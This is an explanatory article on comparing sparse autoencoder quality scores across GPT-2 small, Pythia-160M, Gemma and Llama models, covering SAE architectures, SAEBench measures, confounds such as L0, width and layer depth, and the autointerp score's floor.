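# Comparing sparse autoencoder quality scores across language models of different sizes

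## Sparse autoencoders, the models compared and the scores in a benchmark suite

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), also called a dictionary, is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs, train SAEs because the raw activity is hard to read. One neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, whereas one unit of an SAE, called a latent, may respond to French text and little else.

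Nobody knows the true components of a language model's activity, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, gathered eight of these scores into a benchmark suite, which Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls the de-facto standard. Researchers often compare SAE training methods on a small language model and hope that the best one will also be best on a larger model. This has to be tested, and the answer differs from score to score.

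### How an SAE rewrites an activation

A transformer language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it carries a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. The list at a chosen layer is the activation vector $x$. An SAE has an encoder, which turns $x$ into latent activations $z$, and a decoder, which turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

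$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ measures how far $x$ points in some direction. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the results to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction, in proportion to its activation. In the original design $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises

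$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activations times a constant $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ pushes more latents to zero.

Take an activation vector of three numbers, $x = (2.1, 1.8, 2.4)$, and an SAE with four latents whose directions are $(1, 0, 0)$, $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$, $(0, 0.8, -0.6)$ and $(-0.8, 0, 0.6)$. Let the encoder use these same directions with a bias of $-0.1$ on each latent, and let the decoder bias be zero. The products of $x$ with the four directions are 2.1, 3.0, 0 and $-0.24$. Subtracting 0.1 from each and applying ReLU leaves 2.0, 2.9, 0 and 0, so two latents are active. The decoder adds them up:

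$$2.0\,(1,0,0) + 2.9\,(0,0.6,0.8) = (2.0,\ 1.74,\ 2.32)$$

The squared error is 0.02. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the penalty is 0.049, and the loss is 0.069.

An SAE's width is its total number of latents, which is four in the toy case and typically 4,000 to 65,000 in SAEBench. Its L0 is the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Most published work stays between 20 and 200, while Karvonen and colleagues looked at values up to about 1,000. They advise comparing methods over a range of L0 values, because many scores change with L0 whatever the training method. Width also needs care when comparing across models, because a 16k SAE (16,384 latents) has about 21 latents for each number in a 768-number activation vector but only about 7 for each number in a 2,304-number one.

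### Seven ways to make it sparse

The architectures in SAEBench differ in how they keep L0 low. In the ReLU SAE described above, the bias that silences weak latents also subtracts 0.1 from the strong ones, as the toy case shows. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces this problem to a single threshold that sets both whether a latent fires and the point from which its strength is measured. The L1 penalty makes the shrinkage worse because it penalizes strength as well as firing.

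A Gated SAE uses one path through the encoder to select the latents and another to estimate how strong they are, and it applies the penalty only to the selecting path. JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (2024), gives each latent its own learned threshold and passes any activation above it at full value. With thresholds of 0.1 and no bias, the toy SAE would leave 2.1 and 3.0 unchanged and reconstruct $x$ exactly. A JumpReLU SAE directly penalizes the number of active latents. P-anneal, from *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), keeps the ReLU but lowers the penalty's exponent from 1 during training, so that the penalty comes closer to a count of active latents.

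TopK has no sparsity penalty. It keeps the K largest activations for each token and zeroes the rest, so the researcher sets L0 directly. BatchTopK applies the same average budget across a whole batch. For 100 tokens and K = 40, it keeps the 4,000 largest activations in the batch, so a complicated token can have 70 active latents while a simple one has 10. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports better reconstruction than TopK at the same average sparsity. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch ranking because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, a token's active latents would otherwise depend on the other tokens in the batch.

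Matryoshka SAEs address a different problem, which is that sparsity in a wide SAE favors very specific latents at the expense of general ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. A 300-latent SAE had a latent that fired on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" because a separate latent fired on that name instead.

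Their remedy is to train several nested dictionaries at once, of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, where the dictionary of size $m$ consists of the first $m$ latents. Leaving out an auxiliary term, the loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all of them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \{m_1,\dots,m_n\}} \left\lVert x - \left(W_{\text{dec}}^{\,0:m}\, z_{0:m} + b_{\text{dec}}\right)\right\rVert_2^2$$

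Suppose the female-words latent is among the first $m_1$ and the Lily latent comes much later. If the female-words latent did not fire on "Lily", every smaller dictionary without the Lily latent would reconstruct that token badly, and the loss would rise. So the female-words latent keeps firing on "Lily". The full dictionary's reconstruction is somewhat worse as a result, because its early latents must also work in the smaller dictionaries. The SAEBench version combines this loss with BatchTopK.

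### The language models

Nearly all the comparisons use five language models. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* model card lists 124 million parameters for GPT-2 small, and its *Transformers documentation* lists the model's dimensions. The other figures come from *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), *Gemma 2* (2024) and, for Llama, *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025).

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Activation size |
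|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 12 | 768 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 12 | 768 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.6 billion | 26 | 2,304 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 32 | 4,096 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2 billion | 42 | 3,584 |

GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have 12 layers and 768-number activations. Pythia-160M has more parameters mostly because it uses separate tables for reading tokens in and writing them out, where GPT-2 shares one. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit, while Pythia's developers used the Pile, a public collection of English datasets. Gemma-2-2B differs more from both. Google trained it on 2 trillion tokens, against about 300 billion for Pythia, and trained it to match a larger model's predictions instead of only to predict the next token. A difference in scores between Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B therefore may not be due to size. The Pythia family would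 allow a cleaner test, because its eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were trained on the same data in the same order.

None of the five is a frontier model, and the two smallest are tiny by current standards. Researchers keep using them partly because they require less computation. The two weight matrices of a 16k SAE hold about 25 million numbers for GPT-2 small and 75 million for Gemma-2-2B, and training also requires running the language model over hundreds of millions of tokens to collect its activations. Karvonen and colleagues timed their evaluations of 16k SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, using a consumer graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 3090. The full set took 110 minutes per SAE, after 152 minutes of one-off preparation. At that rate, scoring seven architectures at three widths and six sparsity levels, or 126 SAEs for a single layer, would take roughly 230 hours. A smaller language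 model shortens every step that has to run it.

The other reason is that researchers can download existing SAEs for GPT-2 small instead of training their own. SAEs are becoming available for larger models too. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope provides JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with widths from 16,000 to about a million latents at selected layers. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) released 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, each with 32,000 or 128,000 latents.

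The SAEBench team trained a suite of SAEs for controlled comparison on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, but not on GPT-2 small, despite that model's popularity. GPT-2 small's scores on the same benchmark come from Chanin, who evaluated one ready-made 32k SAE at layer 6, along with two SAEs from Gemma Scope and one from Llama Scope. Pythia-160M therefore often has to stand in for GPT-2 small in comparisons of SAE architectures. This is reasonable because the two models have closely matched dimensions, but the architectures may rank differently on GPT-2 small.

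### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) released a beta version of the suite with the web post *SAEBench* on 10 December 2024. They trained its SAEs on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using only the ReLU and TopK architectures. Version 1.0, released in March 2025, replaced Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, extended the trained SAEs to the seven architectures, standardised their training settings and added the RAVEL test.

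Until then, most proposals for better SAEs were supported only by lower reconstruction error at a given L0. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this can mislead, because an SAE of unlimited width could assign a separate latent to every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1 without helping to explain the language model. They kept reconstruction as one of eight measures, which they grouped by what an SAE should be good at.

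| Measure | Ability | What the number records |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Reconstruction | Share of the model's predictive performance kept when the reconstruction replaces the real activations |
| Automated interpretability (autointerp) | Interpretability | How accurately a language model, given a written description of a latent, predicts which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Concept detection | How well the k most relevant latents alone classify a labelled concept |
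| Feature absorption | Concept detection | How far specific latents have taken over cases from a general one |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Disentanglement | How well removing a few latents rids a classifier of an unwanted cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Disentanglement | How far removing one concept's latents damages only that concept's classifier |
| RAVEL | Disentanglement | Whether changing latents alters one attribute of an entity and leaves its others alone |
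| Unlearning | Disentanglement | How far suppressing latents removes hazardous biology knowledge and spares other knowledge |

The suite has since gained sae-probes, a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets where the original has five.

SAEBench deliberately has no overall score, because users want different things from an SAE, the measures differ in scale and noise, and any weighting would be arbitrary. On Gemma-2-2B, for example, P-anneal consistently beats Gated on absorption but Gated beats P-anneal on loss recovered, so either could rank higher in a combined score, depending on the weights. Autointerp scores are often better at low L0, whereas TPP scores are best at an L0 above 400. Chanin later audited the suite and found another reason to avoid a combined score. SCR and TPP failed basic checks at their standard settings, and an average over all eight measures would have carried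 their faults into every comparison and hidden the source.

### What "holds across scale" can mean

A claim that SAE results hold from small models to large ones can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Absolute scores generally differ between models, and the direction of the difference depends on the measure. Of the four SAEs in Chanin's comparison, the one for GPT-2 small had the highest autointerp score but the lowest accuracy on sae-probes with five latents, 0.724 against 0.785 for Llama-3.1-8B and about 0.80 for the two on Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs also differ in architecture and training, so the gaps are hard to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues warn that they built most of their measures to compare SAEs on the same model.

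It can also mean that scores respond similarly to width and L0 across models. The evidence from Gemma Scope is more encouraging on this point, at least between 2 and 9 billion parameters. On both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, Karvonen and colleagues found that wider SAEs recover more loss and get better autointerp scores, but are less disentangled, with worse scores on absorption, SCR and TPP.

Or it can mean that training methods rank alike, and this is what a researcher needs to know before choosing an architecture on a cheap model. Rankings can agree even where absolute scores do not. If methods A and B score 0.70 and 0.74 on a small model and 0.80 and 0.84 on a large one, every number has changed and B is still ahead. To see when this works, write the score of method $a$ on model $m$, at a fixed width and L0, as

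$$s_{m,a} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_a + \gamma_{m,a}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is the general effect of the model, $\beta_a$ that of the method, and $\gamma_{m,a}$ whatever is peculiar to the pair. The gap between two methods on one model is then

$$s_{m,a} - s_{m,b} = (\beta_a - \beta_b) + (\gamma_{m,a} - \gamma_{m,b})$$

The model's general effect $\alpha_m$ has dropped out, so its size doesn't affect the order of the methods. The order changes only if $\gamma$ outweighs the difference between the methods. Large leads should therefore be more likely than small ones to hold on another model, and if two methods are nearly tied on GPT-2, either could score higher on Gemma.

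The ranking of SAE types can depend on the width and L0 at which they are compared. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs lead on five of the eight measures, mostly at L0 values between 40 and 200 and most clearly at a width of 65k. Above an L0 of 200, the lead often disappears. Two studies of the same language model could report opposite rankings because they compared SAEs at different sparsities, so a reversal between language models is weak evidence of a difference between them unless the sparsities match.

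Some reversals do look like effects of the language model. Karvonen and colleagues report that reconstruction trends were consistent between Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, but that Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia. They think the language model is a more likely cause than the SAEs. SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption all depend on the model having a firm grasp of things like spelling, professions and demographic attributes, which a model with 160 million parameters may lack. If this explanation is right, two methods that differ a great deal can score similarly on a small model because it barely represents the concepts being tested. Karvonen and colleagues did not test it separately.

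## Choosing dictionaries and checking their reconstruction

Comparing scores across language models requires dictionaries that differ as little as possible apart from the language model. SAEBench's suite provides these for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, but the published dictionaries for GPT-2 small mostly come from separate releases by different people, so including GPT-2 small in a comparison introduces more differences.

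### The SAEBench suite

Karvonen and colleagues trained the seven architectures on residual stream activations from one layer of each model, layer 8 in Pythia-160M and layer 12 in Gemma-2-2B. They used widths of 4k, 16k and 65k latents and target L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. They trained every SAE for a given model on the same 500 million tokens of the Pile, in the same order, with the same learning rate and batch size. If a JumpReLU SAE and a TopK SAE from the suite score differently on Pythia, the amount and order of the training data can't be the reason.

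The L0 values are targets. TopK and related architectures hit them, but the L0 of the other architectures depends on their sparsity penalty and can differ from the target. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) remeasured the suite's SAEs in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*. The densest ReLU SAEs on Pythia had an L0 of 336 at a width of 4k and 501 at 16k. On Gemma, the densest had L0s of 702, 981 and 1,272 at the three widths.

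The SAE website Neuronpedia still shows results from the beta release, which included Pythia-70M SAEs, next to the current ones, but the two sets don't belong in the same comparison. Karvonen and colleagues changed how they trained ReLU SAEs between releases, and the ReLU SAEs went from low feature absorption to the highest of any architecture.

### Dictionaries for GPT-2 small

Two SAE releases for GPT-2 small come up often. Joseph Bloom trained a ReLU SAE with 24,576 latents for every layer, and the one for layer 6 has an L0 of about 51. According to the model card, jbloom's *GPT2 Small SAEs*, he trained them on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and used ghost gradients, which revive latents that have stopped firing. OpenAI released a TopK SAE with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 32. According to Yin and colleagues, nobody has released a JumpReLU SAE for GPT-2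 small.

Comparing Bloom's SAE with OpenAI's therefore changes the width and L0 as well as the architecture. More recent releases have not filled the gap. In November 2026, Neuronpedia listed GPT-2 small dictionaries from Bloom, OpenAI, Apollo Research and a group working on attention layers, the newest from July 2024. The only later entries were the model's own neurons and a method called ICA Lens.

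A matched set of SAEs now exists that includes GPT-2 small, but not Gemma. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of SAE on both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, as baselines for testing a method for learning the same dictionary from different random seeds. They used layer 9 of each model and 500 million tokens of the web collection FineWeb, with three widths, three L0 levels and three seeds per setting. The baselines include ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, but not JumpReLU, Gated or P-anneal. The paper links to trained weights, but anyone planning to reuse them should check that they include the baselines.

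*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes four architectures with largely shared settings on Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba.

| Dictionaries | Language models | Architectures | Latents | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench suite | Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B | Seven | 4k, 16k, 65k | Targets from 20 to 640 |
| Bloom, layer 6 | GPT-2 small | ReLU | 24,576 | About 51 |
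| OpenAI, layer 6 | GPT-2 small | TopK | 32,768 | 32 |
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M | Six baselines | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | About 32, 64, 128 |
| *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* | Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-8B | ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | 16k and 65k (Qwen: 65k only) | 80 and 160, except ReLU |

Pythia-160M appears in all three matched sets, so a researcher can use it to compare GPT-2 small with Gemma-2-2B indirectly. The researcher can check whether the shared architectures rank in the same order on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M in the first set, and then whether they do on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B in another. Raw scores aren't comparable across sets, because the sets differ in layer and, at least between SAEBench and Choi and colleagues, in training text.

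### What else differs between two dictionaries

A researcher needs to match L0 first. They can score each architecture at several L0 values, measured on the evaluation text, and interpolate to estimate the scores at a shared L0. For example, on Pythia-160M, the 4k ReLU SAEs have errors of 3.68 at an L0 of 44 and 3.04 at 79 (in units of 0.01). Linear interpolation gives an error of about 3.55 at 51, the L0 of Bloom's SAE. Equal L0 values still don't mean equal compression. An L0 of 640 is hardly sparse for a Pythia activation of 768 numbers, but it is a real reduction for a Gemma activation of 2,304.

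With width, one can match either the number of latents or the number of latents per number in the activation. Matching both isn't possible when the activation sizes differ. The SAEBench widths allow rough matches on the ratio:

| Width | Latents per activation number, Pythia-160M | Latents per activation number, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 4k | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 16k | 21.3 | 7.1 |
| 65k | 85.3 | 28.4 |

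Measured in latents per activation dimension, a 4k SAE on Pythia is close to a 16k SAE on Gemma, and a 16k SAE on Pythia is close to a 65k SAE on Gemma. Bloom's SAE, at 32 latents per dimension, is also close to Gemma's 65k SAE. I know of no theory that settles whether to match SAEs by this ratio or by total latents, since a larger model may need more latents simply because it represents more concepts. Reporting both comparisons is safer, because a conclusion that holds in both probably doesn't depend on width.

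SAEs from different models are usually compared at layers that are the same fraction of the way through each model, because depth affects the scores. Bloom used one recipe for all of GPT-2 small, and the L0 of the resulting SAEs still ranges from 13 at layer 0 to 72 at layer 9. Layer numbers and descriptions can hide differences in depth. Karvonen and colleagues describe both of their layers as middle layers, but the Pythia site comes after nine of 12 layers, counting layer 0 (75% of the way through), and the Gemma site after 13 of 26 (50%). Google DeepMind's newer collection makes it easy to match depths. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists sweeps over width and L0 at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the depth of every model. Comparing at several depths is better than using one, because two models may not process information in the same way at their halfway points.

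SAEs labelled with the same layer of the same model can use different activation sites. Bloom's layer 6 ReLU SAE reconstructs the residual stream before layer 6, while OpenAI's layer 6 SAE reconstructs it after that layer. Yin and colleagues measured a squared error of 0.214 for Bloom's SAE and 0.294 for OpenAI's, a difference due to the site and to the higher L0 of Bloom's SAE. The stream after layer 6 is the stream before layer 7, so the proper match for OpenAI's SAE is Bloom's layer 7 SAE, which has an error of 0.299 and uses 59 latents per token, compared with 32 for OpenAI's.

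A dictionary can score better on text that resembles its training data. SAEBench tests reconstruction on OpenWebText in stretches of 128 tokens. Bloom's SAEs were also trained on OpenWebText, and Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* page lists a context of 128 tokens for the layer 0 SAE. The SAEBench suite was trained on the Pile in stretches of 1,024 tokens, so the test text is less like its training data. Training every dictionary on the same collection avoids the problem. For existing releases, the next best option is to score them on text that none of them were trained on. The documents should also be the same for every model, since the models split text into tokens differently.

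The last difference is normalization, which is how the training code rescales activations before passing them to the SAE. If all activations grow by a factor $c$, the squared error grows by $c^2$ but the L1 penalty only by $c$, so the same $\lambda$ gives a different sparsity. To prevent this, Karvonen and colleagues divide each model's activations by one constant so that their mean squared length is 1, then fold the constant back into the SAE's weights after training. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-2 small instead uses layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector separately, removing differences in activation size between tokens. When comparing SAEs with different normalization, a researcher should convert the reconstructions back to the original scale before scoring and exclude the same tokens from every evaluation. SAEBench skips the markers for the start and end of a text because some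 SAEs were never trained on them.

### Squared error and loss recovered

Few measures are better than raw squared error for comparing SAEs trained on the same model and site. Chanin followed four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B through training and found that no other measure separated them as clearly or as consistently. But raw squared error is nearly meaningless for comparing SAEs across models, because it depends on the scale of the activations. The densest 65k ReLU SAE on Gemma has an error of 0.743, about 59 times the 0.0126 of the densest 16k one on Pythia, yet it preserves more of its model's predictive performance. Scale also distorts comparisons between layers of the same model. In GPT-2 small, the error of Bloom's SAEs rises more than 12,000-fold from layer 0 to layer 11, mostly because activations grow as layers add to the residual stream.

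Dividing by the variance of the activations removes the scale:

$$\text{unexplained variance} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. Multiplying every activation by $c$ now multiplies the top and the bottom by $c^2$, so the ratio stays the same. SAEBench reports one minus this ratio as explained variance. A few very large activations can still dominate the ratio, which is one reason to filter them. For example, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* drops activations more than ten times the reference length.

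Loss recovered measures the effect on the language model instead, by comparing three values of its next-token prediction loss:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^{*}-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0} = 1-\frac{H^{*}-H_{\text{orig}}}{H_0-H_{\text{orig}}}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^{*}$ is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace them. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that gives the same loss as zeros scores 0.

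Zeroing is a very weak baseline. Replacing the residual stream with zeros destroys nearly everything the model has computed, so $H_0-H_{\text{orig}}$ is huge and almost any reasonable SAE scores close to 1. Bloom's layer 6 SAE recovers 98.6% of the loss, but it still raises the prediction loss by 0.142 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss). That makes the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens it is choosing between) about 15% higher. These two figures imply that zeroing raises GPT-2 small's loss by about 10 nats at this site. An improved SAE that cut the increase in loss by 29%, to 0.101 nats, would only move the score from 98.6% to 99.0%.

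The zeroing penalty also differs between models. On Pythia-160M it is about 7.4 nats, so an added loss of 0.1 nats lowers the score by 1.3 percentage points there but only 1.0 on GPT-2 small. The added loss in nats should therefore appear next to the percentage.

A dictionary can score well even if it has mostly failed to train. At the highest L0 level on Pythia, the 65k JumpReLU SAE recovers 99.9% of the loss, although only 1.7% of its latents ever fire on the evaluation text. That is about 1,100 of 65,536 latents, and roughly 600 of them are active on each token. The share of latents that fire at all is worth checking before running anything that takes more compute.

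### The Rational SAE experiment

The work by Yin and colleagues shows how these differences can pass for an effect of model size. They replaced the fixed function $\sigma$ in the encoder with a trainable ratio of two polynomials:

$$\sigma(h) = C_{\text{out}}\left[\frac{\sum_{i=0}^{9} a_i t^i}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{8}|b_j|\,|t|^j}\right]_+,\qquad t=\frac{h}{C_{\text{in}}}$$

The brackets denote ReLU, and all latents share 20 extra parameters. To build a Rational SAE, Yin and colleagues copy an existing SAE, which they call the teacher, and choose starting values that reproduce its behavior. The copy is exact for a ReLU teacher. They then train all the weights on another 20.5 million tokens while keeping L0 close to the teacher's.

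| Language model | Latents | Teacher's L0 | Squared error, before and after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 24,576 | 51 | 0.2142 → 0.2078 | 3.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 16,384 | 501 | 0.0126 → 0.0031 | 75.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65,536 | 1,272 | 0.743 → 0.229 | 69.2% |

The method appears to work far better on Gemma than on GPT-2, but differences in L0 seem to explain this better than model size does. The Pythia teacher uses ten times as many latents per token as the GPT-2 teacher, and the Gemma teacher uses 25 times as many. The Pythia-160M result is also evidence against model size as the explanation, since that model is about as small as GPT-2 small.

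For 4k ReLU teachers on Pythia, the reduction in error grows from 25% at an L0 of 44 to 63% at an L0 of 336. This is mainly because the teacher's own error falls from 0.0368 to 0.0155, while the amount removed barely changes, from 0.0093 to 0.0097. At the suite's L0 level closest to GPT-2's 51, the reductions are 25% to 30% on Pythia and 14% to 18% on Gemma, depending on width. Most of the original gap is gone, and Gemma, the larger model, now gains less than Pythia.

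Depth accounts for some of the remaining difference. Yin and colleagues also upgraded Bloom's SAEs at every other layer of GPT-2 small, with reductions ranging from 1.8% at layer 4 to 21.8% at layer 0. The SAE at the same site as Pythia's, after nine of 12 layers, improves by 12.8% at an L0 of 72, while the 16k SAE on Pythia improves by 26% at an L0 of 55. The improvement on Pythia is still about twice as large, although the two models are nearly the same size. Their SAEs also differ in training recipe and training text.

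The TopK teachers make an explanation based on the language model even less likely. With them, GPT-2 small gains the most, at 9.3% for OpenAI's SAE at an L0 of 32, compared with at most 1.5% on Pythia at L0 values of 20 and 40. If GPT-2's activations left less room for improvement, it should have gained little with either teacher. More likely, the two GPT-2 teachers started with different amounts of correctable error. Yin and colleagues also trained and tested their GPT-2 versions on OpenWebText but trained the Pythia and Gemma versions on the Pile, so the GPT-2 gains may be somewhat inflated. The spread from 3.0% to 75.4% therefore cannot be attributed to model size.

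Even the figures for added loss can be imprecise. On Gemma, added loss fell from 0.031 to 0.016 nats, a reduction of 48.4%. But SAEBench runs Gemma in a low-precision number format that rounds these losses to steps of 1/64, or about 0.016. The measured improvement is therefore a single rounding step, and the true reduction could be considerably smaller or larger.

The evidence for the method is much stronger within a single model. On a 4k ReLU teacher for Pythia, Yin and colleagues repeated the extra training with the new function frozen. The error fell only from 0.0260 to 0.0254, compared with 0.0169 when they trained the function as well. Better reconstruction did not make concepts easier to detect, though. For a 16k teacher with an L0 of about 160, the error fell by 35%, but the accuracy of classifiers reading all the latents only went from 93.69% to 93.71%. This is a weak test of whether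 single latents have become more meaningful, because the classifiers had access to every latent.

### What the evaluations cost

*SAE Bench*, the PyPI page for the current software, adds sae-probes to the original paper's timings for 16k SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with an RTX 3090.

| Measure | Minutes per SAE | One-off setup, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered and L0 | 9 | 0 |
| Autointerp | 9 | 0 |
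| Sparse probing | 3 | 15 |
| sae-probes | 5 | 25 |
| Feature absorption | 26 | 33 |
| SCR | 6 | 22 |
| TPP | 2 | 5 |
| RAVEL | 45 | 45 |
| Unlearning | 10 | 33 |
| Total | 115 | 177 |

Reconstruction is quick to check and needs no setup, so it makes sense to run it first. Checking all 126 SAEs on one model would take about 19 hours, compared with roughly 245 hours for all the tests. SAEs with the wrong L0 or mostly dead latents can then be excluded before the slower tests. RAVEL alone takes 39% of the time per SAE, and leaving out both RAVEL and unlearning reduces the total to an hour per SAE.

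The default settings fit on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, but stored activations can take up to 100 GB of disk space. Autointerp requires a paid OpenAI account. The software supports Pythia and Gemma directly. For other models, such as GPT-2 small, the user has to set a batch size and a number format. To run RAVEL on these models, the user also has to specify where their layers are. The software's PyPI page recommends using the same batch size for all SAEs in a comparison, because batch size can slightly change some results. When the added loss is only a few hundredths of a nat, a higher-precision number format is worth the extra memory.

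## Scoring how well latents can be explained in words

SAEBench uses its autointerp score to test whether a person could make sense of a single latent. Neither squared error nor loss recovered measures this.

### From activating texts to a score

SAEBench runs the model under study on 2 million tokens of the Pile, in sequences of 128 tokens, and picks 1,000 latents at random from those that fire. Karvonen and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for the language-model steps. For each latent, the software does the following:

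1. It collects the sequences on which the latent fires most strongly, plus others drawn with probability proportional to activation.
2. It marks the activating tokens and asks the language model for a description of what they have in common.
3. It assembles a test set of 14 sequences: two with very high activations, two drawn in proportion to activation, and ten drawn at random.
4. It shuffles these, removes the marks, and asks a judge which of them would activate a latent with that description.

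A latent's score is the share of the judge's 14 answers that are right, and the SAE's score is the average over the 1,000 latents. If the judge picks all four activating sequences and wrongly adds one random sequence, the latent scores 13/14, or 0.93. Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models' judgments on this kind of test correlated with human judgments.

The sample contains only live latents, so dead ones don't lower an SAE's score. The 65k JumpReLU SAE on Pythia-160M with about 1,100 live latents would be scored on nearly all of them and not penalized for the other 64,000.

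The decoder also has no effect on the score, which measures only how well words predict when a latent fires. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a 16k SAE on Gemma-2-2B, so that each latent added some other latent's direction to the reconstruction. This ruined the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity, but the autointerp score stayed at 0.790.

### Where the scale really starts

If none of the ten random sequences activates the latent, a judge that always answers "inactive" gets 10 of 14 right, or 0.714. The useful part of the scale is then less than 0.29 wide. Rescaling a score $s$ makes this easier to see:

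$$\frac{s-\frac{10}{14}}{1-\frac{10}{14}} = 3.5\,s-2.5$$

A score of 0.80 becomes 0.30, meaning that the descriptions achieved 30% of the possible improvement over a judge that ignores them.

Very different descriptions can also get the same score. Suppose one description is too broad, so the judge finds all four activating sequences but also flags two random ones. Another is too narrow, so the judge finds only two of the four and flags nothing else. Both score 12/14, or 0.857. Recording the share of activating sequences found and the share of inactive ones wrongly flagged would distinguish these cases.

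The floor of 0.714 is right only for latents that fire rarely. Chanin describes the score as agreement with where the latent actually fires, so a random sequence counts as activating if the latent fires in it. A latent that fires on one token in 1,000 has about a 12% chance of firing at least once in a 128-token sequence, assuming firings are independent. About 1.2 of the ten random sequences would then be activating, and a judge that always answers "inactive" would score 0.63. At one token in 100, the chance is 72%, so most of the test set would be activating and a judge could score about 0.80 by always answering "active". Real firings cluster within texts, which makes these effects smaller, but the floor still varies with how often a latent fires.

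Chanin also measured a floor for the score by giving the 16k Gemma SAE random weights and tuning its threshold to keep L0 at about 125. The random version scored 0.694 and the real SAE scored 0.790, so training raised the score by about 0.10 on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 1. However, Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma Scope SAEs scored well above cruder ways of dividing up the model's activity, namely its neurons, its principal components and the individual numbers in the residual stream.

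### The smallest model scores highest

Chanin ran the full test five times on each of four published SAEs. The last two columns of this table show the mean scores as wrong answers per latent and in the rescaled form, with the floor at 0.714.

| Language model | Latents | Latents per activation number | Mean score | Wrong answers out of 14 | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 32k | 42.7 | 0.868 | 1.8 | 0.54 |
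| Llama-3.1-8B | 32k | 8.0 | 0.860 | 2.0 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65k | 28.4 | 0.839 | 2.3 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16k | 7.1 | 0.820 | 2.5 | 0.37 |

GPT-2 small scores highest, although it has by far the fewest parameters. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is equivalent to about two-thirds of a sequence per latent. The order stays the same when every run uses the same 1,000 latents, so random variation in which latents are tested doesn't explain it. But GPT-2 small's lead over Llama is only 0.008, about half the smallest gap that a comparison of two single runs can reliably detect.

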